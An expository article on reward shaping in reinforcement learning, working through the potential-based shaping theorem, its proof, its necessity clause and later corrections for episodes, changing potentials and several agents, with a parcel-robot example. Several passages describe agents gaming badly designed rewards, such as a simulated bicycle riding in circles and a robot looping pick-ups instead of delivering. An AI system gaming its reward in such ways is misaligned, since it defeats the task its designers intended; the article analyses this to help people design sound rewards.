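# Structural guarantees for reward shaping: potential-based invariance, reward bounds and temporal-logic constraints

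## Rewards, policies and the risk in adding extra reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training, usually for partial progress, so that the program learns faster. The extra reward can also change what the program ends up doing, so researchers have looked for restrictions that provably prevent certain kinds of damage. One is to write the extra reward as a difference between numbers, called potentials, that the designer assigns to the situations before and after each step. Another is to limit the total reward the program can collect. A third is to restrict the behaviour directly with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter the stairwell" or "eventually deliver the parcel".

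### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of a learner (the agent) acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects that chance. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s, by action a, to next state s′.

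In a simple example, a robot must pick up a parcel and deliver it. In state s0 it has no parcel, in s1 it is carrying one, and in s2 it has delivered the parcel and the episode ends. From s0 it can only pick the parcel up, which leads to s1. From s1 it can either deliver the parcel, which leads to s2, or put it down, which leads back to s0. Every action always succeeds. Delivery earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. This is the task reward. It defines the task, and we use it to judge whatever the robot has learned.

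A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For the robot γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 now. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The Q-value does the same for a state and an action together. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on:

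Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

where E stands for the average over possible next states. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action whose Q-value is the highest, on the assumption that all later choices are the best ones too. An asterisk marks these best-case quantities, V* and Q*.

For the robot, delivering from s1 gives a reward of 1 immediately, so Q*(s1, deliver) = 1. From s0 the robot needs one more step, so V*(s0) = 0.9. Putting the parcel down gives no reward and returns the robot to s0, so Q*(s1, put down) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Delivering is therefore better, and the difference comes entirely from delay, because a robot that puts the parcel down can still deliver it two steps later.

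### Why sparse rewards slow a learner down

A robot with three states will complete a delivery within a few tries even if it acts at random, but real tasks are longer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes several ways a reward can make learning difficult. It may be sparse, so that an agent receives only zeros until it has completed a long sequence, such as reaching for an object, grasping it and placing it. It may be delayed, which makes it hard to tell which action earned it. It may also be coarse, with a single score for a whole attempt.

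Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent trained at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received figures for the tilt of the bicycle and the position of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. If it fell after turning the handlebars several times in different directions, it could not work out from the punishment alone which turn was the mistake and which had helped. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, the agent had to fall about 500 times before it could keep its balance. Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback, but she also saw an advantage in it, because the trainer need not know how to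 ride a bicycle, only which outcomes are good or bad.

An agent trained on the task reward alone sometimes hardly learns at all. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in small grid worlds, including DoorKey-8×8, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 training episodes with the task reward alone, agents reached the goal in 2.3% of their last hundred episodes, averaged over ten runs. With extra rewards that a person had designed and tuned, they reached it every time.

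That extra is the shaping reward, F. During training the agent receives

R′ = R + F

and once training is over, as Bahrpeyma stresses, R alone remains the measure of success. The term covers only reward added on top of the task reward. Replacing R by something else is a different operation, and the standard proofs about shaping do not carry over to it. Nor is faster learning assured. In another grid world, FourRooms, Wang and colleagues found that hand-made shaping lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%. A drop like that does not prove that the shaping changed which policy was best, since an agent can also fail to find a best policy that is still there. The bicycle shows the other kind of failure, where the agent learns well and learns the wrong thing.

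### The bicycle that rode in circles

Once the agent could balance, its next task was to ride to a particular place. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, treated this as a composite problem, in which the agent has to stay upright and find its way at the same time. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

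Klassen simplifies the case to a few states in a row with the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step toward the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the pair gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than any fixed goal reward, so it has no reason to finish.

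The same problem arose when Wang and colleagues had a large language model write the shaping rewards for DoorKey-8×8. One of its programs gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a great deal of reward while its success rate stayed at about 5%. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives a human example, in which a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If getting faster counts in the runner's favour and getting slower does not count against it, the best plan is to speed up, slow down, and speed up again.

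### Paying the robot for every pick-up

The same thing happens to the parcel robot, and there we can follow it to the last decimal. Suppose that its designer, hoping to speed up training, adds a shaping reward of 0.5 for every pick-up. A robot that picks up the parcel and delivers it now collects

0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

which looks like an improvement on 0.9. But the robot can also pick the parcel up, put it down, pick it up again, and never stop. It then earns 0.5 on every second step, and each payment is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before:

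0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The loop is therefore worth more than delivery, even once the robot holds the parcel. From s1, delivering is worth 1, while putting the parcel down and continuing the loop is worth 0.9 × 2.63, or about 2.37. A learner that finds the optimal policy for R + F will never deliver anything, so its return under the task reward is zero. Better learning algorithms do not help, because the fault is in the sum they maximise.

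### What makes a guarantee structural

Making the bonus smaller can fix the problem, but how small it must be depends on γ. For a bonus b, delivery is worth b + 0.9 and the loop is worth b/0.19, so the loop wins once b exceeds about 0.21. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore just safe, with delivery worth 1.1 and the loop 1.05. If γ is raised to 0.95, which is an ordinary choice, delivery with the same bonus is worth 1.15 and the loop about 2.05, so the loop wins again. Nobody can do this arithmetic by hand for a task with millions of states, and a designer who could compute the optimal policy to check the bonus would have little need for the bonus.

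A structural guarantee does not depend on such luck. It follows from the form of the reward or of the rule, whatever numbers the designer fills in, as long as the conditions of the proof hold. The best-known example is potential-based shaping, in which the designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and the shaping reward for a step is

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

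Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and they traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. The result holds even when the potentials are inaccurate. Poor potentials can slow learning, but they do not make a suboptimal policy optimal.

Abel and Ho describe this with a distinction from linguistics, between the form of an expression and its meaning. Two sentences can differ in form and mean the same thing, and so can two reward functions, if the "meaning" of a reward function is how it ranks policies. Potential-based shaping changes the form of the reward but keeps the optimal behaviour. The flat bonus for pick-ups changes that behaviour completely, even though it looks just as harmless.

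The distinction matters in practice now that language models write reward functions. Eureka and Text2Reward generate reward code this way, and the rewards they produce have no particular form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) concludes that the invariance theorem does not cover these rewards and that a bad output from the model can change the optimal policy. It recommends using potentials or giving an explicit reason for needing something more general. Wang and colleagues also state plainly that their own generated rewards carry no such guarantee. Such rewards can still work well, and after several rounds of correction theirs brought agents to 97.6% success on DoorKey-8×8, but the evidence for them has to come from testing them on each task.

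### Named facts and the description of the task

So far we have described the robot's states with phrases such as "carrying the parcel", but a real robot has camera images and joint angles, which must be translated into such descriptions. Researchers who describe tasks with formulas or automata therefore start with a list of named facts (propositional symbols in logic), here "carrying" and "delivered", and use a labelling function to determine which of them hold. In *Reward Machines* (2020), this function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of facts that are true of that step. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) uses a simpler version that takes only the state. For the parcel robot, that version returns the empty set in s0, {carrying} in s1 and {delivered} in s2.

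The task description uses these labels. It may be a temporal-logic formula, such as "eventually delivered", or a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads the labels in sequence and gives reward according to the progress so far. The named facts, the labelling function and the formula or automaton together make up the semantic representation, which is everything that describes the task to the learner. The labelling function connects the named facts to the environment. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) calls this "grounding" abstract propositions, and without it nothing would determine when "delivered" is true.

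A shaped reward may be called safe because the added reward F is harmless or because the agent's behaviour is kept within limits, but these are separate properties. To show that F is harmless, we can prove that the optimal policies for R + F are also optimal for R. Limits on behaviour don't establish this. A rule that forbids putting the parcel down would end the robot's loop even with the bonus of 0.5 still in place, but the bonus would be as ill-judged as before. Equally, a harmless F will not keep the robot out of the stairwell if the quickest route leads through it and R contains no penalty for going that way.

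The task itself may also be described incorrectly. Suppose the robot's camera registers "delivered" whenever the parcel touches the floor near the door, and the reward of 1 depends on this label. Dropping the parcel by the door is then an optimal policy for the reward the robot receives. Potential-based shaping will keep that policy optimal, since the theorem compares R + F with R, not with the reward the designer wanted. A rule such as "eventually delivered" has the same problem, because the robot satisfies it on the same false label.

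Formal work often assumes that this problem does not arise. The definition of the labelling function in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes the word "perfect" in brackets and requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode is over. When the labels don't meet that requirement, redesigning the automaton may not help. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives an example in which the labelling function is mistaken and no reward machine can reproduce the true reward from its labels. In the parcel case, this could happen if a delivery and a drop by the door produce the same sequence of labels, because any automaton that reads only the labels must then give both the same reward.

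## The proof that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell compares a decision process with task reward R to the same process with reward R + F. Suppose that F is potential-based, so that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every step. Then every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the reverse holds too. This half of the theorem is the sufficiency clause. The necessity clause concerns shaping rewards that do not have this form: for each of them there is some environment and some task reward in which adding F changes the optimal policies.

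### How the shaping rewards cancel

Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the states that the agent visits in turn. Its first step earns a shaping reward of γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀). The second step earns γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁), but this arrives one step later, so it counts for γ times as much:

γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)

The term −γΦ(x₁) cancels the +γΦ(x₁) from the first step. The third step cancels γ²Φ(x₂) in the same way, and so on down the run. After T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

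F₁ + γF₂ + … + γ^(T−1)F_T = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. The boundary term, γ^T Φ(x_T), approaches zero as the run gets longer if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. With γ = 0.9 and no potential larger than 100 in magnitude, the term is within 0.003 of zero after 100 steps. If the episode ends, a potential of zero in the final state removes the term. The shaping reward over the whole run is therefore −Φ(x₀), whatever the agent does.

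MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) explains this as a reward that the agent later loses. The agent receives γ times a state's potential on entering it and loses the potential on leaving, which is the same amount after discounting. The handout also considers an agent that receives only F and no task reward. Every policy is then optimal, because all of them have the same return, −Φ(x₀).

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) connect the result with physics, the source of the word "potential". The energy needed to move a weight up a hill depends on where the path starts and ends, not on the route between them. They call a reward function conservative if any two infinite runs from the same state collect the same total, and they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly those that come from a bounded potential.

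### Every policy shifts by the same amount

The cancellation holds for each single run, so it also holds for the average over runs when the environment is random. Let V′ and Q′ be the values under R + F. For every policy π,

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

The second line follows from the same argument, because the sum does not depend on how the agent chose its first action. Φ(s) depends only on the state, so subtracting it changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, and the best action remains the best.

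Klassen gives the proof for optimal policies by another route, starting from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again. The right-hand side becomes

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

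The two terms in the middle add up to F, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped process. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, and therefore Q′* = Q* − Φ.

Shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of policies from that state and the gaps between them. If one policy is better than another by 0.1 before shaping, it is still better by 0.1 afterwards. A policy that is nearly optimal for R + F is therefore equally close to optimal for R. If the agent cannot represent every policy, for example because its neural network is too small, the best policy among those it can represent is still the same with and without F.

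The proof does not require Φ to be accurate, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) can take its potentials from a model that may misjudge how close a state is to the goal.

Shaping does change how states compare in value. It subtracts more from the value of a high-potential state than from that of a low-potential one, so V′ no longer shows which states are good starting points.

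### The parcel robot with a potential

We now replace the parcel robot's flat bonus of 0.5 with a potential. Let Φ(s1) = 0.5, so that carrying the parcel counts as progress, and let Φ(s0) = Φ(s2) = 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Step | Task reward R | Shaping reward F | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up (s0 to s1) | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Put down (s1 to s0) | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
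| Deliver (s1 to s2) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

Picking up and delivering is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping. Picking up and putting down is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, even if repeated forever. Under the flat bonus, this loop was worth 2.63, which was more than delivery was worth.

From s1, shaping lowers the return of both options by 0.5. Delivering falls from 1 to 0.5, and putting the parcel down to deliver it later falls from 0.81 to 0.31. Delivering is better by 0.19 with or without shaping.

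Bahrpeyma points out that the proof shows no policy can raise its return by looping, although single steps of a cycle can earn shaping reward, as the pick-up does here. People sometimes state the theorem as saying that a cycle earns no shaping reward, which probably comes from the undiscounted case. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, introduces potentials by requiring that the shaping rewards around any cycle add up to zero, which is correct for γ = 1. In Klassen's row of states, for example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns −1 + 3 and a step back earns −1 − 3, so the two steps total −2, just as they did before shaping.

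With discounting, the shaping rewards around a cycle need not sum to zero. If the agent leaves a state x and returns after n steps, their discounted sum is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(x), which is positive when Φ(x) is negative. Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(s0) = −1 and the other potentials are zero. Picking the parcel up then gives a shaping reward of 1 and putting it down gives −0.9, so the discounted sum for one trip around the loop is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The robot still gains nothing by looping, because any run from s0 collects a discounted total of 1 in shaping rewards, and the 0.19 is part of that total.

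Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the γ in front of Φ(s′). Without it, the terms no longer cancel when later rewards are discounted. If Φ(s1) = 3 and the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each trip around the loop earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, for a discounted total of about 1.58 if the robot loops forever. Delivery is worth 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2, so the robot should loop instead of delivering.

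### What necessity means

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the necessity clause with a counterexample modelled on the one from 1999. It takes three states, u, v and w. From u the agent can go straight to w, where the episode ends, or it can go to v first and then to w. The detour earns more shaping reward than the direct route by

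Δ = F(u, v) + γF(v, w) − F(u, w)

If F comes from a potential that is zero in w, both routes yield −Φ(u), so Δ is zero. Conversely, if Δ is zero for every u and v, then Φ(s) = −F(s, w) is a potential for F. So if F has no potential, Δ is nonzero for some u and v.

Now let the task reward R be Δ/2 for the direct step from u to w and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under R, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under R + F. If Δ is negative, both comparisons are reversed. In either case, the shaping reward changes the optimal policy.

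A robot that can drive straight to its charger or pick up a parcel on the way faces a choice with the same structure. Nobody wants the parcel moved, so driving straight there earns a task reward of 0.1 and the detour earns 0. A flat bonus of 0.2 for pick-ups makes the detour worth 0.2, and the robot takes it. A potential of about 0.22 for carrying a parcel would also add 0.2 at the pick-up, but it would subtract 0.22 on arrival at the charger, which cancels the 0.2 when discounted back to the pick-up.

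The clause thus guarantees that a shaping reward without a potential does harm in at least one environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. A pick-up bonus of 0.2 has no potential that is zero after delivery, but with γ = 0.9 and a delivery reward of 1 it did not change the parcel robot's best policy. Bahrpeyma makes the same point against readers who take the theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes a qualification: other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

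The original proof that no other form of shaping is safe in general assumes that any state might lead to any other. But a designer who works with a grid world knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other, so a counterexample that needs such a jump doesn't apply. Jenner and colleagues close most of this gap. They start from a list of possible transitions and consider every environment consistent with it. They add one condition, which they call distinguishing actions. Wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions must allow each one, so that in some environment consistent with the list the agent controls where it goes. Under that condition, potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is still the only additive shaping that preserves the optimal policies for every task reward. A designer who knows that the world is a grid, but not where the walls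 are, therefore still can't rely on any other additive form.

The parcel robot satisfies the condition because it can leave s1 by two different actions, delivering the parcel or putting it down. So there should be a task reward for which the bonus of 0.2 fails, with the rest of the environment unchanged. A delivery reward of 0.5 instead of 1 is one example. Delivering is then worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, while the loop is worth 1.05.

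The example also shows when a designer can use other forms of shaping. Jenner and colleagues require shaping to be safe for every task reward, but a designer usually has one particular R in mind and sometimes knows the transition probabilities as well. For that case, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. One such change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If a robot's throw lands in the bin half the time, the designer can add 1 for a hit and subtract 1 for a miss without changing any policy's expected return. This is safe only if the probability really is one half.

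Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, because it scales all returns by the same factor and so keeps their order. Unlike moving reward between outcomes, it requires no knowledge of the environment. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a form of potential-based shaping in a task that never ends, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, adding a positive constant rewards delay. For example, an extra 0.2 per step makes the parcel robot's endless loop worth 2 and delivery only 1.28.

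Another way around the necessity clause is to let the shaping reward depend on what the agent has learned. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects an arbitrary bonus at each step using the learner's current value estimates, so that actions that are worse under the task reward stay worse after the bonus. According to Bahrpeyma, this covers bonuses whose total depends on the agent's actions, which a potential cannot produce. The guarantee is weaker than that of the 1999 theorem because it assumes that the learning algorithm settles on stable policies, while the theorem makes no assumption about the learning algorithm.

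### An older result, and the link with initial values

The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the sufficiency half of the result to Porteus, who proved a similar result in operations research in 1975 and called it the transformation method. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus looked for ways to save computation by converting a fully known decision process into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. Ng, Harada and Russell later proved the result again for learning agents and added the partial converse. Both versions use a potential that is fixed over time, a restriction that later work relaxed.

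Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that some learners can do without the extra reward altogether. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a step that earns r and leads to s′, it computes the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and changes Q(s, a) by a fraction α of it. Take two such learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with zeros in its table. The other never receives F, but it starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

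Suppose both parcel robots pick the parcel up and deliver it, with Φ(s1) = 0.5 as before. At the pick-up, the shaped learner's error is its shaping reward, 0.45. The other learner receives no reward, but its table already has 0.5 for s1, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. At delivery, both errors are 1 − 0.5. The shaped learner subtracts the 0.5 as part of its shaping reward, and the other subtracts it as its old estimate. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors are equal at every step if the learners have the same experiences. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so a rule that depends only on differences between action values gives the same choice with either table.

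This also shows why a bad potential cannot change the optimal policy. It acts as a bad initial guess at the Q-values, and Q-learning converges to the same values from any initial guess, given enough experience of every action.

Most of the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between estimates. These include the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its variant that sometimes picks at random. A rule that keeps exploring until some estimate passes a fixed threshold is an exception. Wiewiora extends the equivalence to Sarsa and other algorithms that update their estimates at each step, and for problems with discrete states he recommends setting the initial values instead of shaping. He leaves open whether shaping offers something more when states are continuous. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks or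 for arbitrary learning rules. A network has no table of values to fill in, so adding F to the reward may be easier.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so "the optimal policy" is no longer well defined. Lu and colleagues instead use the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. They prove that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, even when each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ.

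The reason is again that shaping changes player i's return from state s by −Φᵢ(s), whatever the other players do. A change of policy that did not increase that return before shaping therefore does not increase it afterwards. This holds for general-sum games, in which the players' interests may partly coincide, as when two delivery robots share a corridor. The potential-based form is also necessary for this guarantee, which Lu and colleagues show by taking the three-state counterexample and giving the other players actions that have no effect.

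Such games often have more than one equilibrium, though, and some can be better for everyone than others. The theorem shows that shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but shaping can still change which one the learners reach. Two robots that both learn with shaping rewards may settle on a different way of sharing the corridor than they would have without them.

### Speed, unfinished training and the task reward

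None of these proofs shows that shaping helps. The most favourable potential is Φ = V*, which makes the optimal value of every state zero under R + F. For the parcel robot, Φ is then 0.9 in s0, 1 in s1 and 0 in s2. Picking up and delivering the parcel each earn 0, while putting it down earns 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so the robot can recognise the mistake from a single reward. But anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so Lu and colleagues recommend a good approximation. The theorem gives no measure of how good it must be.

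A poor potential can slow learning so much that training ends before the learner finds the optimal policy. Suppose that Φ(s0) = 10 and the other potentials are zero, which rates having no parcel far above every other state. Picking up now earns −10, putting down earns 9 and delivering earns 1. Let a Q-learner with α = 0.1 start from zeros and pick up, put down, pick up again and deliver. Its estimate for putting the parcel down is then 0.81 and its estimate for delivering is 0.1. If training stops here and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, it puts the parcel down every time. The optimal policy under R + F is still to deliver, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot hasn't found it yet. Because the optimal policy is unchanged, Parr describes the damage from a terrible potential as limited, which is fair if training continues for long enough.

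An error in R is more serious because training cannot remove it. In V′ = V − Φ, V is the value under the task reward as the designer wrote it, so if the camera registers a dropped parcel as delivered, shaping does not correct the error.

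## Counterexamples and corrected proofs: the conditions the theorem needs

Potential-based shaping rewards cancel only if the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same potential it gained on arriving. The cancellation fails if the two amounts differ or if the agent never loses the potential it gained. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, including one in a published proof.

### Episodes that end

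The last state of an episode is the simplest case, since the agent arrives there and never leaves. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can go to g1, which earns nothing and has a potential of 1000, or to g2, which earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With the shaping reward, g1 is worth 1000γ and g2 is worth 100 + 10γ, so g1 is the better choice whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors in practice are nearly always larger than that.

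The cause is the boundary term, which is γ^N Φ(x_N) for an episode of N steps. The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so this term rewards the agent for ending in a high-potential state.

A single final state is enough to cause trouble if the agent can avoid reaching it. Suppose that the parcel robot's designer sets Φ(s2) = −2 and Φ(s0) = 0. Picking up and delivering the parcel is then worth

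0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.72

whatever the potential of s1. A robot that picks the parcel up and puts it down forever has no boundary term and collects 0, so the optimal policy is never to deliver.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem if we treat s2 as a state in which the robot stays forever. The robot would then receive γΦ(s2) − Φ(s2) = 0.2 at every later step, which adds up to 2 after discounting. Discounted back to s0, that is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which brings the return for delivery back to 0.9. But a training program normally ends the episode at s2, so the robot never receives the 1.62.

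Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, which is reasonable because the agent takes no actions there. Grześ points out that this leaves the potential of a goal state unspecified, although it still affects the reward for the step into that state. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for that last step to zero, but this moves the problem back one step. Let Φ(s1) = −2 and let the other potentials be zero. Picking up then earns −1.8. If delivery earns only its task reward of 1, the two steps are worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, so the loop, worth 0, is again better. Setting the final state's potential to zero and keeping the shaping reward for the last step fixes this. Delivery then earns 1 + 2 = 3, and the two steps are worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

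Time limits make this condition easy to miss, because any state can then be the last one. Suppose training stops each episode after three steps, with Φ(s1) = 2 and the other potentials zero. A robot that picks the parcel up, puts it down and picks it up again has a boundary term of 0.729 × 2, or about 1.46, which is more than the 0.9 for delivery, so it learns to be holding the parcel when time runs out. Grześ therefore requires the last state of each episode to have zero potential in that episode, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

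The boundary term can also create a new Nash equilibrium when several agents learn together. Grześ uses a game in which the first agent can choose a safe ending worth 9 or let both agents make a second move, which earns 10 if their actions match and −10 if they do not. No equilibrium of this game ends in a mismatch. But if a mismatched ending has a potential of 25 and all other potentials are zero, that ending is worth 15 without discounting. Neither agent then gains by switching its action to match the other's, and the first agent no longer gains by taking the safe ending, so the mismatch becomes an equilibrium.

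A nonzero boundary term can be useful in planning. A program that looks only a few steps ahead leaves out the rewards beyond its horizon, and the potential of the last state it reaches can stand in for them. However, Grześ notes that invariance then holds only in the limit as the horizon grows.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential that drops to zero at the end of a run depends on time as well as on the state. Designers also let potentials change for other reasons, for example so that the agent can improve a rough potential from experience. One system that predates *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) reached an optimal policy although nothing ensured that its potential would converge. The paper mentions a published opinion to the contrary, that an agent's policy cannot converge until its potential has.

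Their proof explains why. Let Φₖ be the potential at step k, and let the shaping reward for the step from s to s′ be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

When the agent arrives at s′, it receives the current potential of s′, and when it leaves, it loses the same amount, even if the potential has changed in between. The shaping rewards over an infinite run then sum to −Φ₀(x₀), provided the potentials stay within fixed bounds throughout training.

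Suppose the parcel robot picks up the parcel when Φ(s1) is 0.5, and the designer raises Φ(s1) to 0.8 before the next step. The shaping reward for leaving s1 must still subtract 0.5. A program that looks up the new value would subtract 0.8, and the robot would lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 because of a revision unrelated to its actions.

Wiewiora's result that shaping is equivalent to choosing the initial Q-values fails when the potential changes during learning, because the initial values can't include later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that the estimates of a shaped learner and an unshaped learner with matching initial Q-values start to differ the first time they reach a state whose potential has changed. For a single agent, this affects only the order in which it explores, and both learners can still converge to the optimal policy. With several agents, different exploration can lead to a different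 equilibrium, so the difference may be permanent.

Many current learners also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them again later. The shaping rewards in the buffer come from old potentials, and a programmer may want to update them. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of doing so. If the program recomputes both γΦ(s′) and Φ(s) with the current potential, the result is ordinary potential-based shaping. However, each later change to the potential gives the learner a slightly different problem, and the theorem does not cover how well it performs over a series of them. If the program recomputes only γΦ(s′) and keeps the stored value of Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel.

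Suppose that all potentials were zero when the parcel robot stored its steps, and that the potentials of s0 and s1 have since risen to 2/9. With only the arrival half updated, picking up and putting down each earn 0.2. Delivering earns 1, because s2 still has a potential of zero. Repeating the loop forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while picking up and delivering is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so a robot that learns from these stored steps will prefer the loop. Raising both potentials by the same amount would have been harmless if the program had updated both halves.

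Bahrpeyma also limits the conclusions we can draw when the potential depends on the learner. If the potential follows a timetable or depends on a summary that evolves by fixed rules, such as a count of visits, we can add the clock or the summary to the state and apply the usual argument. But a potential may also depend on the learner's value estimates, current policy or memory. We would then have to add these to the state, and in Bahrpeyma's view a result about that enormous process does not show that the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged.

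These restrictions are Bahrpeyma's interpretation, not part of the 2012 theorem, and may be stricter than necessary. Even with such a potential, the shaping rewards cancel on every run, as long as the program fixes each state's potential on arrival. But the same step can now earn different rewards at different times, and the standard convergence proofs assume that this doesn't happen.

### Advice that is not a potential

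People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had already extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. Over a run this adds up to −Φ(s, a), which can differ between the actions in a state. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it compares them.

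Even so, advice about actions is hard to write as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, and the advice is lost.

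Their solution is to let the program work out the potential. The expert supplies any reward function R†, and the program learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), from the negative of that reward. Once the table is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

and so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a) on average. The agent receives the expert's reward, but in the form of a changing potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial values Φ₀ would bias the agent's choices. If the table started with zeros, there would be nothing to add back.

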